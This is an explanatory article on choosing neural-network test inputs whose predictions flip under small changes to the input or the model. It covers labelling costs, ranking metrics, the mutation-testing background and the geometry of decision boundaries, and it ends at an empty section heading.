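# Choosing test inputs whose predictions flip under small changes

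## What is a test input near the decision boundary, and why select test inputs at all?

Test input selection means choosing which of a trained model's predictions people should check when they cannot check them all. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled photographs of skin lesions and a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, here benign and malignant. The classifier gets some of the photographs wrong, but nobody knows which, and the hospital can pay dermatologists to label only 200. If 5 percent of the predictions are wrong, there are 500 errors. A random sample of 200 photographs would contain about 10 of them, while a perfect selection would contain 200.

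One family of methods tries to close that gap by slightly changing each photograph or the classifier, then sending the dermatologists the photographs whose predicted class changes. The idea comes from mutation testing, a way of checking the tests of ordinary software. These methods are based on the view that such photographs lie near the classifier's decision boundary and that errors are more common there.

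### Why answers cost more than predictions

Testers select inputs because inputs for neural networks are abundant and easy to collect, but people have to label them, as Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*. No program can supply the right answers, because if one could, nobody would need the network. Labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019). The DeepGini score, which uses only the network's class probabilities, ranked 10,000 images of handwritten digits in 0.45 seconds.

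Simple labels are now cheap, though. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $416 for 5,000 human labels on TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each, and *ACT as Human* (2025) puts a human label for a small photograph at 8 cents. At that price, the hospital could label its whole pool for $800 and would not need to select inputs. Labeling becomes expensive when it requires expertise or repetition. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, point out that several annotators usually cross-check each label and that fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists. Judging the output of a model that looks for security holes in code may require a security analyst, as Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) note in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*.

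A second model can do the labelling cheaply. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. But those labels are predictions too, and they may be wrong on the same inputs as the model under test. In the cheapest procedure in *ACT as Human*, GPT-4o labels 50,000 images and then reviews the labels, but people still handle 5,000 images. Those 5,000 account for $400 of the $600 total, and a person or a program has to select them.

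The cost of predictions also depends on the model. Predictions from a small image model are nearly free. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) puts the rent of a graphics processor at 93 cents an hour and the price of one human-drawn box around an object at 3.6 cents, so an hour of computing costs about as much as 26 boxes. Predictions from a large language model can cost much more. At the GPT-5.2 price above, running 20 reworded copies of each of 10,000 comments would cost around $216, enough to buy about 2,600 human labels at 8.3 cents each. Selecting inputs by small changes makes most sense when running the model is very cheap and labels are very expensive.

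### Failures and faults

A failure is an input on which the model's prediction differs from the correct label. A fault is an underlying cause in the model, and one fault may produce many failures. If the skin classifier treats dark hair across a lesion as a sign of malignancy, that one fault might cause it to misclassify forty photographs. Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Many papers call every misclassified input a fault, and *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, counted 14 names for the task of finding such inputs.

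Failures are easy to count once the test inputs are labeled, but faults are harder to count because a neural network has no faulty line of code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, group the failures by similarity and treat each group as one fault. To check this, they retrained a digit classifier on 85 percent of one group at a time. Over three groups, accuracy rose by an average of 67 points on the rest of the same group and by 21 points on the others. The groups seem to reflect real faults, although the 21-point gain suggests that some groups share causes, and three groups is a small sample.

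A selection method can find more failures than random selection but fewer groups of failures. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepGini on film reviews classified by a simple linear model. The reviews it picked contained an average of 68.5 failures, but these fell into only 2 groups. Random samples of the same size contained about 21 failures, in 4 groups. On digit images DeepGini found more of both, so the film reviews are an extreme case, but they show why a tester should ask whether a method is meant to find more failures or more groups.

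### The boundary and the flip

A classifier typically computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. Suppose the skin classifier reduces each photograph to a single number s, and its probability for "malignant" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The decision boundary is at s = 0, where both classes get a probability of 0.5. The classifier predicts "malignant" when s is above 0 and "benign" when it is below.

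Photograph A has s = 0.1, so its probability of "malignant" is 0.525. Photograph B has s = 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. The classifier predicts "malignant" for both. Darkening both photographs a little is a perturbation (a small change), and in this example it lowers s by 0.3. A now has s = −0.2 and a probability of 0.45, so its predicted class changes to "benign", which is called a flip. B now has s = 1.9 and a probability of 0.87, so its prediction stays the same.

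Changing the classifier can also flip a prediction, because it moves the boundary instead of the photograph. If someone adjusts the classifier's internal weights slightly so that s falls by 0.3 for every picture, A's prediction flips again and B's again does not. Testers can detect either kind of flip without knowing whether A really is malignant, so they can look for flips before paying for labels.

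*Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the decision boundary as the inputs where at least two classes tie for the highest probability. With more than two classes, lower-ranked classes can also tie, as in an input with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but *Dynamics to decision* (2026) excludes such ties from the active boundary. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) counts a point as on the boundary if an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the prediction between two classes. For a network whose probabilities vary smoothly, these definitions pick out practically the same inputs.

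The model's decision boundary may differ from the real one. *Dynamics to decision* distinguishes the learned boundary from the Bayes boundary, which for two classes is the set of inputs with a true chance of one half of belonging to each class. A photograph near the learned boundary may be an easy case for a dermatologist, or it may show a lesion that nobody could classify from a photograph, and we can't tell which from the flip alone.

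Whether an input is "near" the boundary depends on the kind of change, so calling it near means little without naming the perturbation. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes that ordinary images lie close to the boundary with high probability, because adversarial examples exist: images with a tiny, deliberately computed alteration that changes the prediction. Yet the same networks tend to withstand random noise well. Nearly every image is therefore close to the boundary in the worst direction, though many are far from it in a typical one.

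### What the 200 labels are for

The hospital might want its 200 labels for quite different purposes. It might want to find as many failures as possible. It might want to know how accurate the classifier is on all 10,000 photographs. Or it might want material for retraining. (Hu and colleagues add a fourth purpose, picking the best of several models.) Zhang and colleagues write these aims as optimisation problems over a chosen set S whose size equals the budget:

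- **Finding failures:** choose S so that the model's accuracy on S is as low as possible.
- **Estimating accuracy:** choose S so that accuracy on S is as close as possible to accuracy on the whole pool.
- **Retraining:** choose S so that the model, once retrained with S, is as accurate as possible on the inputs outside S.

By these definitions, finding failures conflicts with estimating accuracy, because a set full of failures makes a good model look bad. One of Zhang and colleagues' test cases is a small network that classifies 98.68 percent of 10,000 digit images correctly. Across budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, DeepGini's selections contained about 51 failures on average, and random selections contained about 1. But estimating the model's accuracy from DeepGini's selections would have given an error of about 41 points, compared with 1.3 for random selections. Retraining on the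 random selections also produced a larger gain, 0.96 points compared with 0.45.

The pattern holds across their 22 classification settings, at least for the first two aims. On average, DeepGini found 59 failures and misestimated accuracy by about 36 points, while random sampling found about 16 failures and misestimated accuracy by about 2 points. Distance-based surprise adequacy, which compares an input's internal representation with those of the training examples, found the most failures, 105 on average. Retraining on its selections left the models slightly less accurate than before.

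A tester can reduce the conflict between finding failures and estimating accuracy by drawing inputs at random but giving the risky-looking ones a higher, known chance of selection. Weighting each result to account for that chance then corrects the estimate. Asgari and colleagues tried a range of such designs on language models that classify code and found no systematic trade-off between the two goals. Taking only the 200 most suspicious inputs rules out the weighting correction, because the other inputs had no chance of selection.

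Li and colleagues distinguish "selection," which picks a subset within the budget, from "prioritization," which puts every input in order. Cutting off a ranking after the first 200 inputs gives a selection. A ranking also helps when the budget is uncertain, because if the money runs out after 120 labels, the dermatologists have still labeled the 120 most suspicious photographs. But a good sample for estimating accuracy has to resemble the whole pool, and sorting inputs by their individual scores will not generally produce one.

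### Confidence scores

The obvious alternative to looking for flips is to use a confidence score, which is any measure of certainty computed from the class probabilities of a single model run. Four such scores are in common use. Suppose the skin classifier has a third class, "infection", and gives photograph P the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and photograph Q the probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The entropy column uses natural logarithms.

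| | Top probability | Margin | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | max pᵢ | largest pᵢ − second-largest pᵢ | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 1 − Σ pᵢ² |
| Sign of risk | low | low | high | high |
| P | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.856 | 0.545 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.040 | 0.625 |
| Checked first | tie | P | Q | Q |

The DeepGini score is the chance that two classes drawn independently according to the model's probabilities differ. For P, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.0025) = 0.545. Feng and colleagues prove that the score is highest only when all classes are equally likely, and they describe the inputs with the highest scores as the ones near the decision boundary.

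That description is exact for two classes, where all four scores rank inputs in the same order, but only approximate for three. P's top two probabilities are much closer to a tie than Q's, yet DeepGini and entropy rank Q ahead of P for the dermatologists because Q's probability is more spread out across the classes. Only the margin measures the gap between the top two probabilities, which a perturbation has to close to flip the prediction, so it is the fairest baseline for a flip-based method.

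All four rely on the network's probabilities, which can be high for a wrong answer. Byun and colleagues give the example of an adversarial image that looks just like an ostrich to people but that a network classifies as a panda with 99 percent confidence, so no formula applied to those probabilities will flag it.

### Scoring a ranking

Researchers can compare rankings by how early the failures appear in each. One measure of this is RAUC, the ratio of areas under the curve. It is the area under the curve of failures found against inputs checked, divided by the area for a perfect ordering, which puts every failure first.

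If a ranking of ten inputs places the three failures at positions 1, 3 and 6, the running count of failures found is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which adds up to 23. A perfect ordering gives 1, 2 and then eight 3s, which add up to 27. RAUC is 23/27, or about 0.85.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because random orderings of these ten inputs average 16.5/27, or 0.61, and even the worst possible ordering gets 0.22. In the hospital's pool, with 500 failures among 10,000 photographs, a random order would average 0.51. A useful method therefore has to score above about one half.

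Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), an older measure from ordinary software testing. For n inputs with k failures, APFD is 1 − (sum of the failures' positions)/(kn) + 1/(2n). The ranking above scores 0.72, and a perfect ranking of the same inputs would score only 0.85. This maximum depends on the failure rate, so raw values from pools with different failure rates are hard to compare. Dividing by the area for a perfect ranking fixes this by making the maximum 1 for every pool.

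RAUC over a whole pool also gives weight to positions that nobody will reach. RAUC-100 counts only the first 100 inputs in both the ranking and the perfect ordering. In the small example, stopping after three inputs gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 out of a possible 6, or 0.67, well below the 0.85 for the full list. For a hospital that can afford to label only 200 of 10,000 inputs, the front of the list matters much more than the rest.

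## How did mutation testing come to be used for ranking tests?

Mutation testing began as a way to judge the tests of ordinary programs. A tester makes one small change to a program, such as swapping one operator for another, and runs the existing tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. A test is said to kill the mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. If no test kills the mutant, the tests would also miss that mistake if a programmer made it.

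### A comparison changed at its boundary value

Suppose the hospital also has an ordinary booking program, which refers a patient to a dermatologist when a lesion is at least 6 millimetres across. The rule is d ≥ 6, where d is the diameter in whole millimetres. The program passes its two tests, which check that a 2 mm lesion gets no referral and a 9 mm lesion gets one.

A mutation tool can replace the operator ≥ with each of the other five comparisons. The table shows which mutants each test kills, including an added third test at exactly 6 mm.

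| Mutant's rule | 2 mm test | 6 mm test | 9 mm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| d > 6 | – | kills | – |
| d ≤ 6 | kills | – | kills |
| d < 6 | kills | kills | kills |
| d = 6 | – | – | kills |
| d ≠ 6 | kills | kills | – |

The original two tests kill four of the five mutants. The survivor, d > 6, differs from the real rule only for a lesion of exactly 6 mm, so adding the 6 mm test kills it. This mutant is also the mistake a person is most likely to make, since "at least 6" and "more than 6" are easy to confuse.

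The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, here 0.8 before the addition and 1 after it. The score leaves out equivalent mutants, which no test could kill. For example, if a program returns the larger of two numbers by checking whether x ≥ y, changing the check to x > y never changes the output, because when x and y are equal, returning either gives the same result.

Mutation tools insert only very simple mistakes, so the score matters only if simple mistakes are related to real ones. Two assumptions connect them, and the first is that programmers write nearly correct programs. Ideally, a tester would have a finite set of inputs that only a correct program could handle without error. No finite set can rule out every incorrect program, because someone could write one that gives right answers on those inputs and nonsense on the rest. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical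 and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, therefore consider only programs "written by a competent programmer who had a good understanding" of the task. They assume that such a program, if wrong, is close to a correct one. The tests then only have to distinguish the correct program from programs close to it, and mutants are a sample of those programs.

The second assumption is the coupling effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) reports that tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. If a programmer had got both the operator and the number wrong and written d > 7, the 6 mm test would catch that too. The coupling effect is a generalisation about programs and is not guaranteed to hold for a particular one.

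### From judging tests to ordering them

Large projects rerun their old tests whenever the code changes, and developers want to start with the tests that will fail. They cannot know in advance which ones will, so they rank tests by a substitute measure. The traditional measure is coverage, or how many of the program's statements a test executes. Gregg Rothermel and colleagues proposed an alternative called fault-exposing potential, which puts the tests that kill the most mutants first. Killing a mutant is a stricter requirement than coverage because a test has to execute the altered statement and also produce a different result. All three tests in the table execute the comparison, but only one kills the mutant d > 6.

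Rothermel's ranking has a total and an additional version. The total version sorts tests by the number of mutants each one kills. Every test in the table kills three, so they tie. A fourth test at 3 mm would also tie, even though it kills the same mutants as the 2 mm test. The additional version picks one test at a time and counts only mutants that the tests already picked haven't killed. After the 2 mm test is picked, the 6 mm and 9 mm tests each kill one more mutant and the 3 mm test kills none, so the 3 mm test goes last. Rothermel and colleagues found the additional version more effective.

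Researchers also began using mutants to evaluate test orderings. Comparing two orderings requires programs with known faults, and most early experiments used faults planted by hand. Andrews (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared planted faults with real ones and concluded that mutants gave trustworthy results on the data available at the time. Do and Rothermel (2006), in *On the Use of Mutation Faults in Empirical Assessments*, then ran two controlled experiments that scored test orderings by how quickly they caught mutants. Ordering the tests could speed up detection, but the gain varied with the faults and the test suites.

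A 2015 experiment combined both roles. In *Mutation-based Test-Case Prioritization in Software Evolution*, Lou, Hao and Zhang reasoned that new faults mostly occur in newly changed code, so they counted only the mutants on statements that changed between an early version of a program and a later one. They used 14 versions of three Java projects and built 312 faulty programs, each containing five mutants. When they ordered individual test methods, their ranking beat total coverage on 264 of the faulty programs and lost on 43. Against additional coverage, it won on 162 and lost on 140, but the difference was not significant. When they ordered whole test classes, it did worse than additional coverage, winning on 128 and losing on 171.

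This is weak support for ranking by kills. There was no random ordering to compare with, and mutants supplied both the ranking and the faults. The two sets of mutants came from different versions of each program, but the same tool made both. A ranking built from mutants might well be better at finding mutants than at finding programmers' mistakes. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) called it unclear how far results on mutants represent results on real faults. The software-testing researcher Kapfhammer says that a 2018 paper he wrote with Paterson and others casts doubt on using mutants to evaluate test orderings.

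Shin, Yoo and colleagues provided much better evidence in *Empirical Evaluation of Mutation-based Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2018), which used 352 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. On average, each fault had about 1,570 relevant tests, and only two or three of them detected it. For each fault, they generated 100 orderings with most methods and 30 with the slowest, then compared how early the fault-detecting tests appeared.

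Ranking by additional kills was significantly better than random order for 275 of the 352 faults (78 percent), tied on 56 and was worse on 21. It also beat additional statement coverage on 236 faults and lost on 58. A hybrid that also rewarded tests for telling mutants apart did a little better, beating random order on 304 faults and losing on 14. So for ordinary programs, the number of mutants a test kills helps predict whether it will catch a real fault. Running the mutants took about 11 minutes per fault, while computing the order took about two seconds. Shin and colleagues left out five other faults because their mutants took too long to run.

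### Mutants of neural networks

A neural network has no comparison operator to swap. Its behaviour comes from its training data, its training program and the numerical weights that training produces, and researchers have mutated all of these. DeepMutation, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, was the first framework to cover changes both before and after training. Before training, a tester can alter the data or the program and then train a new network. After training, a tester can alter the finished network directly: change some weights, block the effect of some neurons or remove a layer. (Removing a layer works only where its input and output have the same shape, since otherwise the network breaks.)

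Some mutants are too badly damaged to be useful. Nearly every input would kill a network that gets nearly everything wrong, so testers couldn't use it to distinguish between inputs. A later tool, DeepMutation++, therefore discards any mutant whose accuracy falls below 90 percent of the original's, as well as any killed by more than 20 percent of the inputs.

What counts as killing a mutant is less obvious for neural networks than for programs, and the choice of definition greatly changes the score. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four images of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7, which the original network classifies correctly. One mutant misclassifies the first two images, and a second misclassifies all four.

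The standard definition counts a mutant as killed if it misclassifies at least one image that the original got right, so the score is 2/2, or 1. DeepMutation counts the pairs of a mutant and a class in which this happens. It happens in two of the ten digit classes for the first mutant and three for the second, so the score is 5/20, or 0.25. DeepMutation++ gives each image a killing score, which is the share of mutants whose output on it differs from the original's. The first two images score 1 and the other two score 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

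The killing score is the one that matters for choosing inputs, because it is computed for a single input and does not require the correct label. For a classifier, it is the model flip rate, which is the share of slightly changed copies of the model whose predicted class for the input is different from the original model's.

DeepCrime, a 2021 tool by Humbatova and colleagues, has 24 mutation operators that all act before training and imitate faults people had made in deep learning systems. Training involves chance, so two networks trained from identical data and code will disagree on some inputs, and a single disagreement between the original and a mutant cannot show that the mutation had an effect. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and each mutant many times, and counts a mutant as killed only if the difference in test set accuracy between the two groups of networks is statistically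 significant and large enough.

This is a sounder test of whether a mutation matters, but it is poorly suited to selecting inputs. Accuracy is measured over a whole test set, so a DeepCrime kill does not single out any input, and measuring accuracy requires labels. DeepCrime is also slow. On a small digit classifier, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues needed more than 123 hours for an analysis with DeepCrime that took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which changes the finished network. Critics object, however, that such changes do not resemble real faults.

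### Does a mutation score predict fault detection?

TEASMA is a method for deciding whether an unlabelled test set is good enough to be worth labelling. It addresses the realism objection by checking whether scores from mutants that take little compute to produce track fault detection, whether or not the mutants resemble real faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues counted faults much as Zhang and colleagues did, by grouping similar failures, in this case failures on the training images. A set of images detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that fault's group, and its fault detection rate is the share of faults it detects.

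They then drew many random subsets of the training data, 300 at each size, and computed the mutation score and fault detection rate of each. They fitted a curve to those points to predict any new set's detection rate from its mutation score alone. Across six combinations of network and image collection, they compared predicted and actual detection rates on subsets of the test data. R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line explains, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. In an expanded version of the study, with seven networks and six image collections including ImageNet, the minimum was also 0.94, and the typical prediction error was 9 percentage points, about half that of two rival measures based on how test inputs relate to the training data.

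These correlations are strong, but probably in large part because the subsets differ in size. Adding images to a set never lowers the number of mutants it kills or faults it detects, so larger sets tend to score higher on both. Set size alone might also have predicted fault detection well. Raw mutation scores also can't be compared between networks. A score of 0.8 went with a fault detection rate of about 0.2 for one network and about 0.8 for another, which is why TEASMA fits a separate curve for each network.

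The most relevant result for choosing individual photographs is a negative one. In TEASMA, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues scored each subset by the average killing score of its images, and the correlation with fault detection was below 0.1 in every setting. This does not show that flip-based selection, which ranks inputs by the same killing score, is ineffective. The number of detected faults grows as a set gets larger, while an average does not, so the two were unlikely to correlate strongly across random subsets of many sizes. The experiment also did not compare high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. TEASMA is good evidence that mutants can help to judge a whole test set, but it does not establish whether an image that kills many mutants is more likely to be misclassified.

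### Where the analogy breaks

A killed mutant shows that a test would detect a change to the program, but not that the current program is wrong. Developers ranking the tests of ordinary software need to detect changes, because their program already passes its tests and will later be modified. The ranking estimates which tests will reveal a bad change. The experiment by Shin and colleagues matched this situation. They mutated the fixed version of each program and then put the real fault back, so the fault was another change to that version.

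The hospital's dermatologists, by contrast, want to know which of the skin classifier's current predictions are wrong. Nobody is about to change the classifier, so any fault would already be in the model from which the mutants are made.

Suppose the hospital's policy was to refer lesions of at least 8 mm, but the programmer typed 6 in the booking program. The program wrongly refers lesions of 6 and 7 mm. A 7 mm input kills the mutants d ≤ 6, d < 6 and d = 6. A 9 mm input, which the program handles correctly, kills the same three. Kills cannot distinguish the wrong answer from the right one here, because every mutant derives from the program rather than the policy.

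Ranking mistakes also do more harm with the photographs than with ordinary tests. Ordinary tests come with expected results, and developers usually run the whole suite in the end, so a poor order only delays the discovery of a fault. The photographs have no expected results until somebody pays to have them labeled, and a photograph ranked too low to be selected may never get checked.

Flip-based selection therefore needs another reason to think that predictions that flip under small changes are more often wrong. The assumption that programmers are competent could provide one if it also applied to trained models. A nearly correct classifier would differ only slightly from a perfect one, so the photographs whose predictions flip under slight changes are the ones on which the two might disagree. But a training algorithm does not have "a good understanding" of its task. The fault that makes a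 classifier treat dark hair as a sign of malignancy may produce confident errors far from the decision boundary, and small changes would not flip those predictions. PRIMA, a 2021 method that ranks inputs using mutants of both the model and the input, depends on wrong predictions flipping more often than right ones, and this has to be measured.

Changing the input instead of the model has closer precedents elsewhere in software testing, such as boundary value analysis, in which testers choose inputs at and just beside the edges of a range because programmers often make mistakes there. The edges normally come from the specification. For the 8 mm policy, a tester would try 7, 8 and 9 mm, and the 7 mm test would fail. Flips instead locate the edge that the program uses. Changing each diameter by 1 mm flips the program's answer only at 5 and 6 mm, so a tester who checked those two sizes would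 find the error at 6 but miss the one at 7. This is still better than choosing sizes at random, because the program is wrong on two of the ten sizes from 1 to 10 mm, but on one of the two that flips select. The advantage exists because the program's edge is in the wrong place. If the programmer had typed 8, flips would have selected 7 and 8 mm, and the program would have been right on both.

The other precursor is metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's outputs relate to each other when nobody knows the correct output. For example, rotating a photograph of a lesion should not change the diagnosis. If a classifier labels the original "benign" and the rotated copy "malignant", a tester can tell without asking a dermatologist that at least one prediction is wrong. Similarly, if a model and its mutant disagree about the same photograph, at least one of them is wrong, but it may be only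 the mutant, which nobody will ever use. With a rotated photograph, the error is always in the model under test, because that model made both predictions.

That conclusion holds only if the change preserves the correct answer, which is safer to assume for a rotation than for a heavy blur that hides the lesion's edge. Metamorphic testing also treats the inconsistency itself as a failure, whereas the hospital is asking about the original photograph, which the classifier may have got right even if it got the rotated copy wrong.

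## Why would a prediction that flips be more likely to be wrong?

There are two reasons to expect a prediction that flips to be wrong more often. Classes overlap near the decision boundary, so a classifier makes more errors there, and inputs near the boundary also flip most easily. Errors may also occupy small pockets surrounded by correct predictions, so a small random change to a misclassified input usually moves it out of the pocket and flips the prediction. If overlap is the only reason, flips mostly repeat what a tester can already see from the model's class probabilities. Flips could add information if there are also pockets, by exposing errors that the model makes with high confidence.

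### Overlap near the boundary

Some lesions look about as benign as they look malignant. The skin classifier gave photograph A a 52.5 percent probability of being malignant and photograph B a 90 percent probability. Suppose these probabilities match how often lesions that look like each photograph are malignant. "Malignant" is then the best available prediction for both, but it is wrong 47.5 percent of the time for lesions like A and 10 percent of the time for lesions like B. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) makes the same general point that either label could plausibly be right near the boundary.

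Errors can be concentrated near the boundary even when no lesion is ambiguous, because training may put the learned boundary slightly in the wrong place. The classifier then misclassifies every input between the learned boundary and the true one, just as the booking program with 6 typed instead of 8 fails only at 6 and 7 mm.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured this on a task where they could compute the true boundary. The network has to decide whether the curve in an image crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a short list of numbers and computes the right answer, so there are no labelling mistakes and no shortage of training data. After training on 66 million images, the network classified 98.75 percent of new ones correctly. To estimate how close an image was to the true boundary, Kindermans and Staats adjusted its underlying numbers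 until the right answer changed. 6 percent of ordinary images were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53 percent of misclassified ones. Those figures imply an error rate of about 11 percent for images that close to the boundary and about 0.6 percent for the rest.

This is strong evidence for overlap, but only in an unusually well-trained network. When trained on about 33,000 images, the same network got only 89 percent right, and its extra errors may have been elsewhere. The hospital also doesn't know the true boundary, so it can only look for the learned one.

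Some classifiers directly compute an input's distance from their decision boundary. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) used one of these, a support vector classifier, to sort metal alloys. The median distance was 0.745 for misclassified alloys and 1.233 for correctly classified ones, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

A neural network's output doesn't include such a distance, so *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used agreement between runs as a substitute. It ran each image through a network 50 times, randomly switching off some of the neurons each time, so every run in effect used a different mutant. It then grouped the images by the share of runs that agreed on the most common class. Accuracy rose with agreement for all four networks tested, regularly enough to estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled images to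 within 2.6 percentage points. This shows directly that unstable predictions are more often wrong, but the method assumes that the unstable images lie near the boundary.

### Pockets of error

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, propose that a classifier's errors lie in small pockets surrounded by inputs it classifies correctly. A well-trained classifier should be right on most slightly changed copies of a lesion photograph, even if it is wrong on the original. Suppose it is right on 97 percent of the copies. A randomly drawn copy then flips the prediction about 3 percent of the time if the original was classified correctly, and about 97 percent of the time if it was not. Real differences will be smaller, because a small change to a misclassified photograph often leaves it inside the pocket.

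Pockets and overlap affect flips differently, even for inputs that are equally close to the boundary. An input just on the wrong side of a smooth boundary flips as often as one just on the right side, so a flip shows only that the input is close to the boundary. A wrong prediction inside a pocket flips more often than a correct prediction at the same distance from the boundary, and most of the flipped copies get the correct class.

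Adversarial examples show that small regions of error exist near almost every image. When Kindermans and Staats attacked their network by altering pixels, its accuracy fell from 98.75 to 12.86 percent, and the resulting errors were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary images are. But ordinary images seldom fall into those regions. When the attack could only turn one drawable curve into another, accuracy never fell below about 94.8 percent. In this task, at least, overlap seems to explain more of the errors that occur without an attacker than these regions do.

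"Pocket" may also be slightly the wrong word, since these regions seem to be connected to the rest of their class. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of images that a network put in the same class and searched for a continuous path between them that stayed in that class. They found one for all 1,000 pairs in each of three experiments, including one where the second image was in the class only because an attack had put it there. Such an image would be on a thin strip connected to the rest of its predicted class.

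Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the search from paths to surfaces. They joined four images of one predicted class in a loop and tried to fill the loop with further images of that class. At the resolution they tested, they succeeded for all 6,000 loops across six networks. This doesn't rule out sealed pockets, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a loop can slide around a small pocket. Whether a region is a sealed pocket or a thin connected strip hardly matters for flips, since a random step leaves either about as easily.

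To fit partly random labels, a network has to memorise individual images that disagree with their neighbours, which ought to create pockets. *APEX* (2026) reports that as the share of random labels rose, it took steadily less noise in the network's internal activations to change its predictions. Noise in the input or the weights showed no such consistent trend. If random labels do create pockets, changing the input or the weights, as testers normally do, may not reliably detect them.

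### What happens at a straight boundary

A short calculation gives the flip rate for a two-class classifier with a straight boundary. Suppose the classifier computes a score s = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of s decides the class, as with the skin classifier, so the boundary is the flat surface where s = 0. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives an input's distance from this boundary as d = |s|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

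Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The score changes by a weighted sum of the noise values. That sum follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The prediction flips if the change is towards the boundary and larger than |s|, which is |s|/(σ‖w‖), or d/σ, standard deviations. Therefore:

flip probability = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

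| Distance from the boundary | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 30.9% |
| σ | 15.9% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% |

The number of pixels affects how far the noise moves the image, although it does not appear in the formula. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a linear model that gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Its boundary is about 0.23 from the original image. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the boundary. Yet 99 percent of the copies don't cross the boundary, because nearly all the movement is parallel to it. Real networks behave similarly. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tried random changes five times as large as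 a successful attack, which typically caused errors on fewer than 5 percent of images.

In this two-class case, ranking inputs from smallest to largest margin gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest flip probability. Since ‖w‖ and σ are the same for every input, a larger |s| always means a larger margin and a lower flip probability for the skin classifier.

Computing the margin also takes much less computation than counting flips, and it is more precise. The margin takes one run of the model, whereas an input at 3σ would flip in only about 1.3 of every 1,000 copies, so estimating its flip rate would take thousands of runs. Suppose the noise shifts the skin classifier's score by a standard deviation of 0.3. Photograph A, with a score of 0.1, flips in 37 percent of copies. Photograph B, with a score of 2.2, flips in fewer than one copy in a trillion. Thousands of photographs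 like B would all show zero flips, though their margins would still differ.

So flips can add information only where the boundary is curved or the probabilities are misleading. Curvature can greatly change how often a prediction flips. If a misclassified image of 3,072 numbers is at the centre of a ball-shaped pocket of radius d, and σ is one tenth of d, a typical noisy copy moves about 5.5d from the centre, so nearly every copy leaves the ball. At the same distance d from a flat boundary, the flip probability would be Φ(−10), which is practically zero.

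Two studies of the curvature of real boundaries suggest that flips will usually track the margin. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1 percent of an image's noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, in several networks, the distance to that error was close to what the linear formula predicts. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images and found the boundary flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. But Ford and colleagues made their comparison on correctly classified images, and Fawzi and colleagues averaged over a random sample. Neither study shows whether the boundary is more curved around errors, which the pocket explanation requires.

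Uniform overconfidence makes a model's probabilities misleading but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so flips could help only if the model is more overconfident about some inputs than others. This does happen. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes confident failures as a structural blind spot of top probability. But a flip-based method catches these failures only if small changes to the input also flip the prediction.

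### Measured flip rates

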